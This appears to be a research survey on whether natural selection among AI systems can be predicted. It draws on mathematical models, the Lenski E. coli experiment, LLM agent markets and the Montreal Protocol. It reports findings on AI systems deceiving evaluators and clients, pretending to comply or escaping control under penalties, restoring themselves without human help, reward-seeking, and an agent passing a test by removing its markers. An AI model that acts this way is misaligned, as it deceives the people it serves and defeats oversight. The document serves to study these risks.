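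Harris uses a simple case to show that fitness doesn't have to rise. Suppose each program can propose only one successor, so the tree is a single line. Fitness along the line can then follow any sequence, such as 2, 1, a half, a quarter and so on towards zero. At any moment all the programs in existence are the same, so selection has no variation to act on, and the transmission term of the Price equation accounts for the whole change in fitness. Harris admits it seems odd that an intelligent system would keep designing worse successors, but the example proves that self-design and selection don't guarantee improvement by themselves.

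He then gives a condition that does guarantee it, which he calls locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and from then on produces only exact copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, the average fitness of the population converges to that limit.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the chance of locking is 1%. Programs that are still redesigning themselves can multiply at most tenfold in a generation, and at least 1% of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 9.9. A locked line with a fitness above 9.9 outgrows it, and the fittest locked lines outgrow the other locked lines. If we assume only that every program has a 1% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness might swing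 up and down forever. Its long-run geometric mean could be as low as 0.1, at which the population would shrink by 90% each generation.

So selection among self-designing systems can have a predictable end, in which almost every system is a locked copy and self-improvement has practically stopped. A company could arrange for locking and check that it was happening. A more important assumption is that a locked copy keeps its fitness, since each program in Harris's model has a single fitness that never changes. An exact copy of the first ChatGPT would be as capable as the original was in 2022, but hardly anyone would pay to run it now. The proof doesn't apply where fitness depends on what rivals offer, as it does in a market. Even where the proof applies, it doesn't show when this end would come, and nobody knows how high the limit is or what kind of program would reach it.

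If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer keeps bad programs rare. Each new fittest program may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring come to dominate the population, and a large share of those offspring may be useless. Average fitness then rises without limit while large numbers of useless programs keep reappearing. That would matter a great deal if one bad program could cause a catastrophe.

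### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris also supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Programs pass on the two traits independently. If ability contributes at most 10 and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, which requires the maximum of both. Under the locking condition, the population's fitness converges to 13, so selection maximises deception along with ability. The evaluators would see ratings rise and then level off, just as they would if every system were honest.

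This forecast depends on Harris's assumptions that deception doesn't reduce a program's ability and never lowers its fitness. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough for deception to lower their fitness, the fittest programs would be honest. A company could measure deception's effect on fitness by secretly adding deliberately deceptive models to the candidates and seeing whether its evaluators rated them higher, but it would learn only about the kinds of deception it already knew how to build.

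Harris suggests using automatic tests on well-defined tasks to allocate computing power. Systems could still cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. He acknowledges that his model is very simplified. It leaves out communication between AI systems, and it doesn't let one lineage borrow code from another. Müller and colleagues expect such borrowing to be an important source of new abilities.

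### Helping people as insurance

Butler's 1863 letter also suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine whether selection would have this effect and find that dependence alone isn't enough. If one lineage of AI systems makes people healthier and richer, those people have more to spend on every lineage, including those that did nothing for them. The helpful lineage uses its own resources to help while its rivals share the benefit, so it gains on them only if people favor it in their spending.

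Copies of a model share the same parameters and often the same data centres, so a single flaw or power cut can disable them all at once. Lo and Zhao think people might then restore the systems that have been helpful before the others. If they did, being helpful would improve a system's chances of recovering from a failure.

In the model, each lineage passes on a probability f that any one of its copies will help people. The numbers here are illustrative. In the 90% of generations that are normal, a copy that helps people leaves 1.5 copies, and one that keeps all its resources for itself leaves 2. In the other 10%, a shared failure occurs. People restore the helpers, which leave 1 copy each, but rarely restore the others, which leave 0.05 on average.

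A simple average favours not helping, since a copy that never helps leaves about 1.8 copies per generation and a helper only 1.45. But populations grow by multiplication, and one terrible generation can wipe out the gains of many good ones. Over ten generations with one failure, a lineage that never helps grows about 26-fold and one that always helps grows about 38-fold. A lineage in which 35% of copies help grows about 86-fold, because it does fairly well in normal times and still has something left after the failure. In the long run selection favours whichever lineage has the highest expected logarithm of growth, which in this case is

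0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(0.05 + 0.95f)

This is highest when f is about 0.35.

Now suppose that systems which don't help become able to restore themselves, and leave 0.5 copies after a failure instead of 0.05. Everything else stays the same, including how grateful people are. Over the same ten generations, a lineage that never helps grows 256-fold, while one in which 35% help grows only about 150-fold. The favoured value of f falls to 0.

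The result also depends on the copies acting independently. If all the copies of a lineage did the same thing in each generation, they couldn't spread the risk, and selection would favour either constant help or none. Copies of one model have the same parameters and often respond alike, so any forecast of a stable mixture is seriously doubtful. Researchers could test how independently copies act by giving many of them the same choice and counting how often they agree.

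### How the incentive disappears

Lo and Zhao's general formula shows what sustains helpfulness. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in a generation, and c the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. Let s be the accuracy with which people direct their help, so that they restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the systems' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. If people offer no rewards in normal times, the favoured share of help is

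f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

with f set to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The rest is what the insurance loses because unhelpful systems can get restored anyway, either by people's mistakes or by their own efforts.

If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, f can't exceed 20% even if people never make mistakes. It falls to zero if people are right less than about 86% of the time, even if the systems can't restore themselves at all. It also falls to zero once the systems' own capacity reaches about a fifth of people's, however accurate people are. Selection can therefore stop favouring help before AI systems become fully independent.

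The systems could reach that point in several ways. A lineage might devote resources to its own repair. Once self-repair protected it more than helping people did, selection would switch abruptly from favoring help to favoring self-repair, with no gradual decline to warn anyone. Or the AI population might grow until people had too little capacity to restore each system. With the numbers above, systems whose own capacity was 2% of people's would reach the limit after their population had grown about tenfold, without any improvement in their design.

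People might also stop directing their help to the AI systems that have behaved well. Identifying those systems takes effort, and everyone benefits from the better systems that result, so people who check face the same problem as Alexander's fish farmer with his filter. In the model, if the benefits are fully shared, people who don't check leave more descendants, until nobody checks and no AI system gains by helping. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it from the beginning. This part of the forecast is weaker than the mathematics suggests, because Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited habit and don't allow for alternatives, such as a government that taxes everyone to pay inspectors.

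A similar argument applies to people's own skills. If keeping the ability to manage without AI reduces people's growth by 30%, and AI fails in 3% of human generations, selection favours keeping that ability only 10% of the time. As AI becomes more reliable, people keep fewer independent skills and become less able to restrain it.

Even if AI gives people some help, it may not be enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-serving activity makes it shrink, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of simulations, every run had the same parameters and starting populations, and only the timing of AI failures varied. People survived in 52% of 1,000 runs, so someone who knew every parameter exactly, but not when the failures would happen, could have predicted the outcome little better than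 by guessing. In one run, five early failures held back the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow and become worth helping. In another, only one failure happened in the same period, AI grew too fast, and people died out.

The forecast is firmer when AI systems can't restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, each failure then destroys more of the AI population, which gives people a chance to recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI can't drive people to extinction in this case.

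These predictions depend heavily on values that nobody knows. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges and found that in 2.4% of them, selection favoured enough help for humans to survive. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7%. They warn against reading either figure as a probability. The frequency of shared failures is especially uncertain, because there is no record of events like the ones in the model. Self-restoration would be easier to measure, since a company could cut off a system's human support in a test and see how much of the system recovered.

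The most important assumption may be that people don't reward helpful systems in normal times. If they do, and the extra reward makes up for the resources that helping uses, selection favours systems that always help, even if failures never happen. If people identify helpful systems with 90% accuracy, a reward worth an eighth of a system's normal resources would make up for helping that uses 10% of them. Companies already earn most of their money by selling help of some kind, but customers pay for what they like, which isn't always good for them.

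### Penalties and pretence

People can also punish systems that don't help by refusing to run or copy them. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of system under such a policy. A self-directed system ignores people's wishes and risks the penalty. A compliant system helps, which reduces its growth by 10%. A third kind only pretends to help, which reduces its growth by 15%, and a fourth gives up 20% of its growth to copy itself where people have no control. Evaluators misjudge a self-directed or compliant system 10% of the time. The table shows each kind's growth under different penalties, as a fraction of a self-directed system's growth with no penalty.

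| Share of growth removed by the penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Systems do best by ignoring people under the mild penalty, complying under the moderate one, and pretending to comply under the harsh one. Evaluators mistakenly punish a tenth of compliant systems, and under the harsh penalty those mistakes are severe enough to make pretending the better strategy. Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

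The upper limit exists because evaluators make mistakes. If they misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliance would do better than pretence under any penalty, even a complete ban. In this example, a regulator would gain more by halving its errors than by raising its fines. Evaluators can estimate their error rate by testing systems whose behaviour they already know. The effort needed to pretend is harder to measure and probably falls as systems become more capable. If pretending came to take less effort than really helping, no penalty would favour compliance.

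Lo and Zhao also simulate what happens when such control ends. In three cases, they used penalties and rewards to make an AI population helpful, then removed both. With 50 AI generations to each human one, the population still helped at least 87% of the time on average during the first human generation. Selection was lowering that rate towards 48%, 38% or 20%, depending on the case, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Someone who saw hardly any change over thirty years might wrongly conclude that the helpfulness would last. If the domesticated AI that Boudry and Friederich describe went feral, it could happen this slowly.

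### Speed and the wrong target

Adaptation under selection can be fast if systems can also learn and redesign themselves. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population in which only 1 in 10,000 members already behaves in the way that works best after conditions change. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of its lost growth. If the other members also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on what they have learned, it takes about 22. If each of them also tries one new variant of itself per generation, it takes about 6, and with ten variants about 4.

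The figures depend on the assumed rates of learning and search. In this example, learning outpaces selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation. Still, the figures suggest that a forecaster who estimated the pace of AI evolution from that of animals could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

Researchers can measure how fast successive models close a gap if they know what the models should do. If the evaluator has the wrong target, more search only brings a system to that target sooner, and its scores improve just as fast as they would with the right one. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites coding agents. One of its agents got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

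In the model, natural selection eventually corrects such a mistake because it depends on real results rather than scores. Members that behave in the right way grow faster and replace the rest. But their advantage shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so small errors last longest. If the evaluator's target is a quarter as far off, the correction takes about 16 times as long. The correction also works only if some members still behave in the right way, which here means whatever way makes the population grow. Selection wouldn't correct a mistake that hurt people but didn't slow the AI systems' growth.

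### Tests that miss what matters

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of AI models that developers select by a test. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value, which is how much good it really does. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. Selection doesn't act on true value directly, so true value changes only through its correlation with the test score.

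About 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, meaning they scored well but did harm, when test scores were unrelated to real value, and none did when the two matched perfectly. How strongly the test influenced reproduction mainly changed how quickly the population reached its end state, and hardly affected what that state was.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from a good group, a roughly neutral group and a deceptive group. The good and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average, and the neutral ones did worse. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% were counted as deceptive at the end. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the neutral group that happened to score well and do some harm. Part of the rise is real, since selection removed neutral beliefs and kept deceptive ones.

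Eicher also tried several remedies. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising real value reduced deception but also lowered the models' test scores, which a company might not accept. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, on its own, slightly lowered the real value of the final population. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, which kept supplying new beliefs, deception fell by about 9 percentage points, real value rose, and scores stayed about the same. He didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

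The forecast depends on the correlation between test scores and the real value of a model's beliefs. Eicher sets this correlation in the simulation, but a company would have to measure it. To do that, it would need to know the real value of the beliefs, which would make the test unnecessary. A company could instead compare old test scores with the harm that models later did, but only for harm that somebody had noticed and traced to a model.

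### Selection within a training run

Selection also happens while developers train a single model, as the experiment on deference to users' suggestions showed. A central question is whether this selection favours reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever its users or developers want.

According to *Physics of RL*, an online essay that uses a toy model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. A trick that suits only one kind of task then gets less practice, whereas reward-seeking can work on all the tasks.

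A simplified example shows why this might happen. Training can reinforce a strategy only when the model tries it. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about traits, which can't spread if none of the model's answers show them, however much reward they would bring. Suppose that on each kind of task the model tries a task-specific trick once in 100 attempts, and that on any task it reasons about the grader once in 10,000. Training consists of 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, each trick gets about 100 trials and reasoning about the grader gets about 10. With a thousand kinds, each trick gets only about one trial, while reasoning about the grader still gets about 10. The general strategy gets more trials than any one trick, and so a head start, once there are more than 100 kinds of task. If it had been ten times rarer at the start, it would have needed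 more than 1,000.

*Physics of RL* similarly reports that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety needed grows as a power of how rare reward-seeking was initially, so the model's starting point matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer process in which a habit that is common before training gets more chances to earn rewards and so becomes even more common.

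Researchers can measure this starting point better than most quantities in the other mathematical models, by sampling an AI model's answers many times before training. But a strategy that appears once in a million attempts is easy to miss, and an AI model may reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. The forecast also assumes that reward-seeking earns about as much on every task as the special tricks do, which researchers would have to check task by task.

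*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about task variety, because all four versions came from the same run. To test that, a company would have to train otherwise identical models on more and less varied tasks, using the same amount of computing power, and compare how much each one sided with its grader.

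## What experiments with evolving populations show

Researchers who model selection mathematically decide how fitness works, but those who experiment with real bacteria or language models set up an environment and then find out which variants do well in it. Experiments can therefore test whether someone who knows the selection pressure can predict the result.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution's outcomes are predictable. In *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* (2008), the science writer Ed Yong describes how the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life from some point in the past. Gould thought small accidents would make it turn out very differently. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thought evolution could take many routes but would reach only a limited number of outcomes.

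### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, or roughly 2,400 generations in an uninterrupted year. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can thaw and grow again. According to Michigan State University (2025), the populations had reached 82,000 generations when they returned to the university after three years in Texas.

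*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that all twelve populations evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Many of the useful mutations occurred in the same genes in several populations, but they rarely made the same change to the DNA. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates than the others, and the twelve differ considerably in how well they grow on other foods. A forecaster in 1988 could therefore have predicted the direction of the shared changes in every population but almost none of the specific mutations.

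Researchers measure the fitness of bacteria by growing two strains in the same flask and comparing how fast each multiplies. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations, though fitter by this measure, yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are bigger.

Lenski's group has also tested a forecast of how much fitness would rise. An earlier study had fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations, they were:

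levelling off: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The levelling-off formula caps fitness at about 1.70, while the power law predicts gains that keep shrinking but never stop. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared both formulas with new measurements of nine populations, leaving out three that they couldn't test in the usual way. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9%, and the levelling-off formula 1.3%. The last 10,000 generations are the fairer test, since neither formula had been fitted to them. Fitness rose by 2.7% over that period, compared with predictions of 1.7% from the power law and 0.5% from the levelling-off formula.

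The power law predicted well, though its predictions were a little low. But the researchers kept the environment the same every day for decades, an advantage no forecaster of AI will have. The result also counts against an end-state forecast that many people would have found obvious, that bacteria in a constant environment soon run out of ways to improve.

### The flask that found a new food

The broth also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. A recipe from 1950 included citrate for another purpose, and later laboratories left it in. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, some cells in one of the twelve flasks began to do so. By generation 33,000 their descendants had become much better at it, and the population had grown several-fold. By 2018 none of the other eleven populations had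 evolved this ability.

The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Zachary Blount, who worked in Lenski's laboratory, and his colleagues tested this by using the frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its past and replay its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and rarely even in those. This supports the second explanation, because a single rare mutation should have appeared about as often in early samples as in late ones.

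Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, later put the first citrate mutation into older strains to measure its effect. In the original ancestor it raised fitness by about 1%, but other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers crowded it out. The mutation was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from later generations, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. It became useful again only in some lineages. By then the population was improving more slowly, so a cell with a small advantage had time to acquire further mutations before its competitors eliminated it. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, an earlier adaptation to feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells, probably made the mutation useful again.

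Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether history mattered so much. They report that their laboratory got citrate users within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the bacteria's only food. When they copied Lenski's method but moved the bacteria to fresh broth weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. Lenski's strain of *E. coli* has a broken gene that makes it harder to get the full benefit of citrate. Minnich and Hovde used a different strain, and they think that with it all twelve flasks would have evolved citrate users quickly.

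This is a good reason not to call the new ability a fluke. A biologist who knew the strain's genes and the feeding schedule could have said that citrate use was possible and what would make it evolve sooner. But the replays all began with bacteria that had the same broken gene, so the gene can't explain why only the later samples succeeded. Knowing about the gene also wouldn't have let anyone predict which flask would change, or that it would take 15 years.

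Other laboratory work mostly fits the same pattern. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species and found that populations in the same conditions usually change in the same general direction. They differ more in particular traits, and still more in their genes. A new environment can also erase some effects of history. When researchers moved bacteria from Lenski's twelve populations to a broth with a different sugar, maltose, the populations' fitness differed widely at first but became much more similar within 1,000 generations.

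There are exceptions. Five populations of algae that evolved with extra carbon dioxide responded in two very different ways. In one of Lenski's flasks, the lineage that eventually won had at first been less fit than the one it replaced. Replays of the experiment showed that it won because it was more likely to produce very useful mutations. A forecaster who ranked the lineages by their early fitness would have predicted the wrong winner. Harris's mathematical model of self-designing AI allows for the same outcome.

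### Evolving programs

Computer scientists have been evolving programs for decades, and the programs have often surprised them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers in the field, including some in which evolution exposed hidden bugs in the code. The collection can't show how common such surprises are, because it leaves out experiments that went as expected.

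Language models made it possible to evolve instructions written in plain English. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game in which the best-performing half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model and fell among those built on another. But the agents knew the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. The experiment also had no comparison group without selection.

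### Twenty agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without either problem. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

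In one kind of market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

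At the start the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, and so would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, it had to get 80% of the sums right in the market with fines, or write no more than 100 tokens in the market that charged for them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, and also ran a neutral version ten times. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
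|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted that fines would make agents more accurate and that charging for tokens would make them briefer. The 10% figure is surprising because nothing in that market penalised accuracy. The prompts that spread where tokens cost money included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. The silent agents were less accurate because they had stopped writing out their working, which usually helps a language model do long sums.

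The neutral version had no payments and no bankruptcies. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Any steady change would come from the rewriting, which Price's equation counts as transmission. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs that could be chance. If the rise wasn't chance, the model tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, and part of the rise to 94% had nothing to do with selection. That part was probably less than half, because the neutral version replaced nearly three times as many agents per round as the market with fines did. In the market that charged for tokens, selection would have had to overcome this tendency to bring accuracy down to 10%.

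Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's accuracy and the number of tokens it used was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the neutral version, so the link was already in the model and wasn't created by selection. When the charge for tokens selected for short answers, accuracy fell too.

Silent agents took over because talkative ones ran out of money. No agent could have been strategising, because the agents were never told how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, got no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote their prompts wasn't told the rules either. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

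Pilgrim and colleagues compare these agents, which collect a fee for useless answers, with the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicts. The comparison depends on a market that pays for any answer. Customers who checked the agents' sums would stop paying, but, as the paper points out, people often can't or don't bother to check what an AI tells them.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge. They used one model and one kind of arithmetic, and they chose the task because they already knew that accuracy and length went together. An agent with a calculator wouldn't need to write out its working, so the link would probably disappear. They also didn't test a market that priced both accuracy and length. The careful agents wrote 283 more tokens than the silent ones and got 84 more sums right in every hundred. These figures suggest that, with tokens at 1 unit each,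 the careful agents would do better in such a market only if the fine for a mistake was above about 337 units.

### Winning customers and contracts

El and Zou's simulated sellers adapted differently, through training that changed the model itself. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained each model on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. After training, one pitch for a watch case promised "soft and flexible silicone", a material that was not in the product description.

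Competition for attention had opposite effects on disinformation in the two models. After one kind of training, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against the original model's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won about 52.4%, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Someone who knew only that both models were competing for attention couldn't have predicted whether disinformation would rise or fall in each.

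El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. Election disinformation had risen by about a quarter with the first audience but did not change on average with the second. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour had also risen with the first audience but fell slightly with the second. It therefore looks fairly safe to forecast that sellers will exaggerate, but whether competition makes AI more harmful in general depends on the audience.

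These results would be easier to interpret with a control like Pilgrim's neutral condition, such as a model trained on randomly chosen pitches. One of the Qwen models won almost no extra sales after training, yet its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The training itself may have caused part of the change.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents rewrite their own instructions. The researchers tested six leading models, each of which competed for contracts, learned the outcome, and then revised its strategy once. There were 50 imaginary contracts, each with two bidders and a client who could see only what the bidders said. In one, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is cheap but needs 21 days, and the other is fast but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements. A separate model,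 which was given the true facts, counted the false claims.

Among agents whose instructions did not mention deception, all six models came to win more contracts and deceive more often. GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. For Qwen, these shares rose from 8% to 44% and from 52% to 68%. However, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions at the start, so the experiment shows deception becoming more frequent and more effective but does not show honest agents becoming dishonest.

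The size of the gain is also doubtful. The starting figures match those of a separate test in which each agent made a single pitch. No bidder in that test won more than 12% of the contracts, even though the client was told to choose one of the two bidders.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that, because it involved a single revision by one bidder, with no population competing over many generations and no agent losing business later because of an earlier lie. Its agents also knew they were supposed to win and could work out how, unlike the agents in Pilgrim's markets.

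In a smaller test with ten contracts and three models, some agents were advised to win without lying. Gemini won every contract under this advice, but about 40% of its statements still contained falsehoods. It also made more separate false claims per session than agents without the advice (more than 5, compared with about 3.7). Ying and colleagues think this suggests that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. A simpler reading is that the agents told more lies in fewer statements.

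Strategies that encouraged deception also worked better on new contracts. Qwen won all of them with a deceptive strategy and 67% with the supposedly honest one. That makes sense if clients can't check bidders' claims, because an agent can make the same false promise about a deadline to any client, while an honest bidder has to find a real advantage for each contract.

### Which side effects were predictable

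An observer could have predicted the fall in accuracy before Pilgrim's agents paid for any tokens, by trying various prompts with no money at stake and comparing how much the agents wrote with how often they were right. Predicting the size of the fall would have been harder. In the market with fines, an extra 131 tokens went with a rise of 57 percentage points in accuracy. Extending that trend in a straight line to 160 tokens correctly predicts a fall, but it gives an accuracy of about −29%, which is impossible.

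People can predict a side effect this way only if they think to measure the right trait. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three of Lenski's other populations had come to need citrate too. It helped them take up iron, though they didn't eat it, and without it they no longer grew as well on glucose. Nobody watching the flasks would have noticed this dependence while the broth contained citrate.

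Language models also have hidden links of this kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models trained on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. When researchers asked them about other subjects, between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that methods for suppressing one unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, also changed how models responded to harmful requests. Usually the models became safer, but a Llama model steered away from sycophancy did not. A developer who knows about such links can test for them in the next model, but the Llama result suggests the links may differ between models.

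The lies told to clients and customers were predictable without measuring a correlation, because a false promise wins business whenever the buyer can't check it and the seller never meets the buyer again. Forecasting this kind of side effect mainly requires knowing what the people or systems doing the selecting can observe.

Neither kind of knowledge would have been enough to predict citrate use. Before it evolved, no cell in the flask could feed on citrate, so there was no variation in the trait to measure. Biologists could have listed it as a possibility, along with many others that never happened. A company that tests its current models for linked traits faces the same problem with abilities that none of those models has yet.

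## Whether cooperation makes outcomes foreseeable

Cooperation is best suited to a commitment problem, in which rivals foresee a bad result but none can prevent it alone. Alexander's fish farmers have this problem. They lack only a way to make sure that nobody switches off his filter, so a contract with inspectors and fines would be enough. Cooperation is less suited to helping companies foresee a side effect that they can't foresee alone.

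A knowledge problem arises when partners can make and keep an agreement but don't know what it will cause. Suppose the farmers sign their contract, and the filters slowly leach a chemical that stunts the fish in each farm's own pens. Inspectors and fines make cheating unprofitable, but they don't reveal the chemical. The contract may even make the chemical harder to discover, because once every farm has a filter, nobody can compare fish raised with and without one, and the farmers might blame the feed. Even a singleton, with no rivals to restrain, could make this mistake.

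The firms in the advice market have both problems. Suppose they agree that no assistant may side with its customers more than 60% of the time, and independent testers enforce the limit. An assistant could stay within the limit by disagreeing with customers about spelling while endorsing everything they did in their quarrels. If customers prefer that assistant to a candid one, it will spread.

### Why cooperation can still help

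Even partners who can't foresee a side effect can limit the damage by slowing a product's spread. Suppose a harm takes two years to notice. If use of the product doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in that time. If an agreement slows the doubling to once a year, use grows only fourfold, and there is much less to undo.

Partners can also pool what they learn. If a dangerous response turns up once in 5,000 tests, a company that runs 1,000 tests has an 18% chance of seeing it. If ten companies' models share the flaw and each company runs 1,000 tests, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them sees it. An agreement can divide this testing among companies that would each prefer to leave it to the others.

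An agreement also makes mistakes easier to reverse. A company that withdraws a popular but harmful product by itself loses customers to its rivals, but if all the companies selling it withdraw it on the same day, none gains an advantage.

Those who pool information may also share mistakes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources, A and B. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs if it sent at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent everything to A and completed six jobs. The other seven sent almost everything to B and completed two to four jobs. When the researchers mixed the same numbers within groups, A's overall share hardly changed, but nine groups completed all eight jobs.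 Similarly, AI companies that all relied on one safety test could miss the same flaw.

Cooperation makes some things much easier to forecast. If governments agree to end production of a chemical by a certain year and can enforce the agreement, anyone can use the timetable to predict future production, but not what people will use instead.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the contents of many spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

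Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later meetings tightened the timetable, so industrial countries largely stopped production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty dealt with the commitment problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer members comply.

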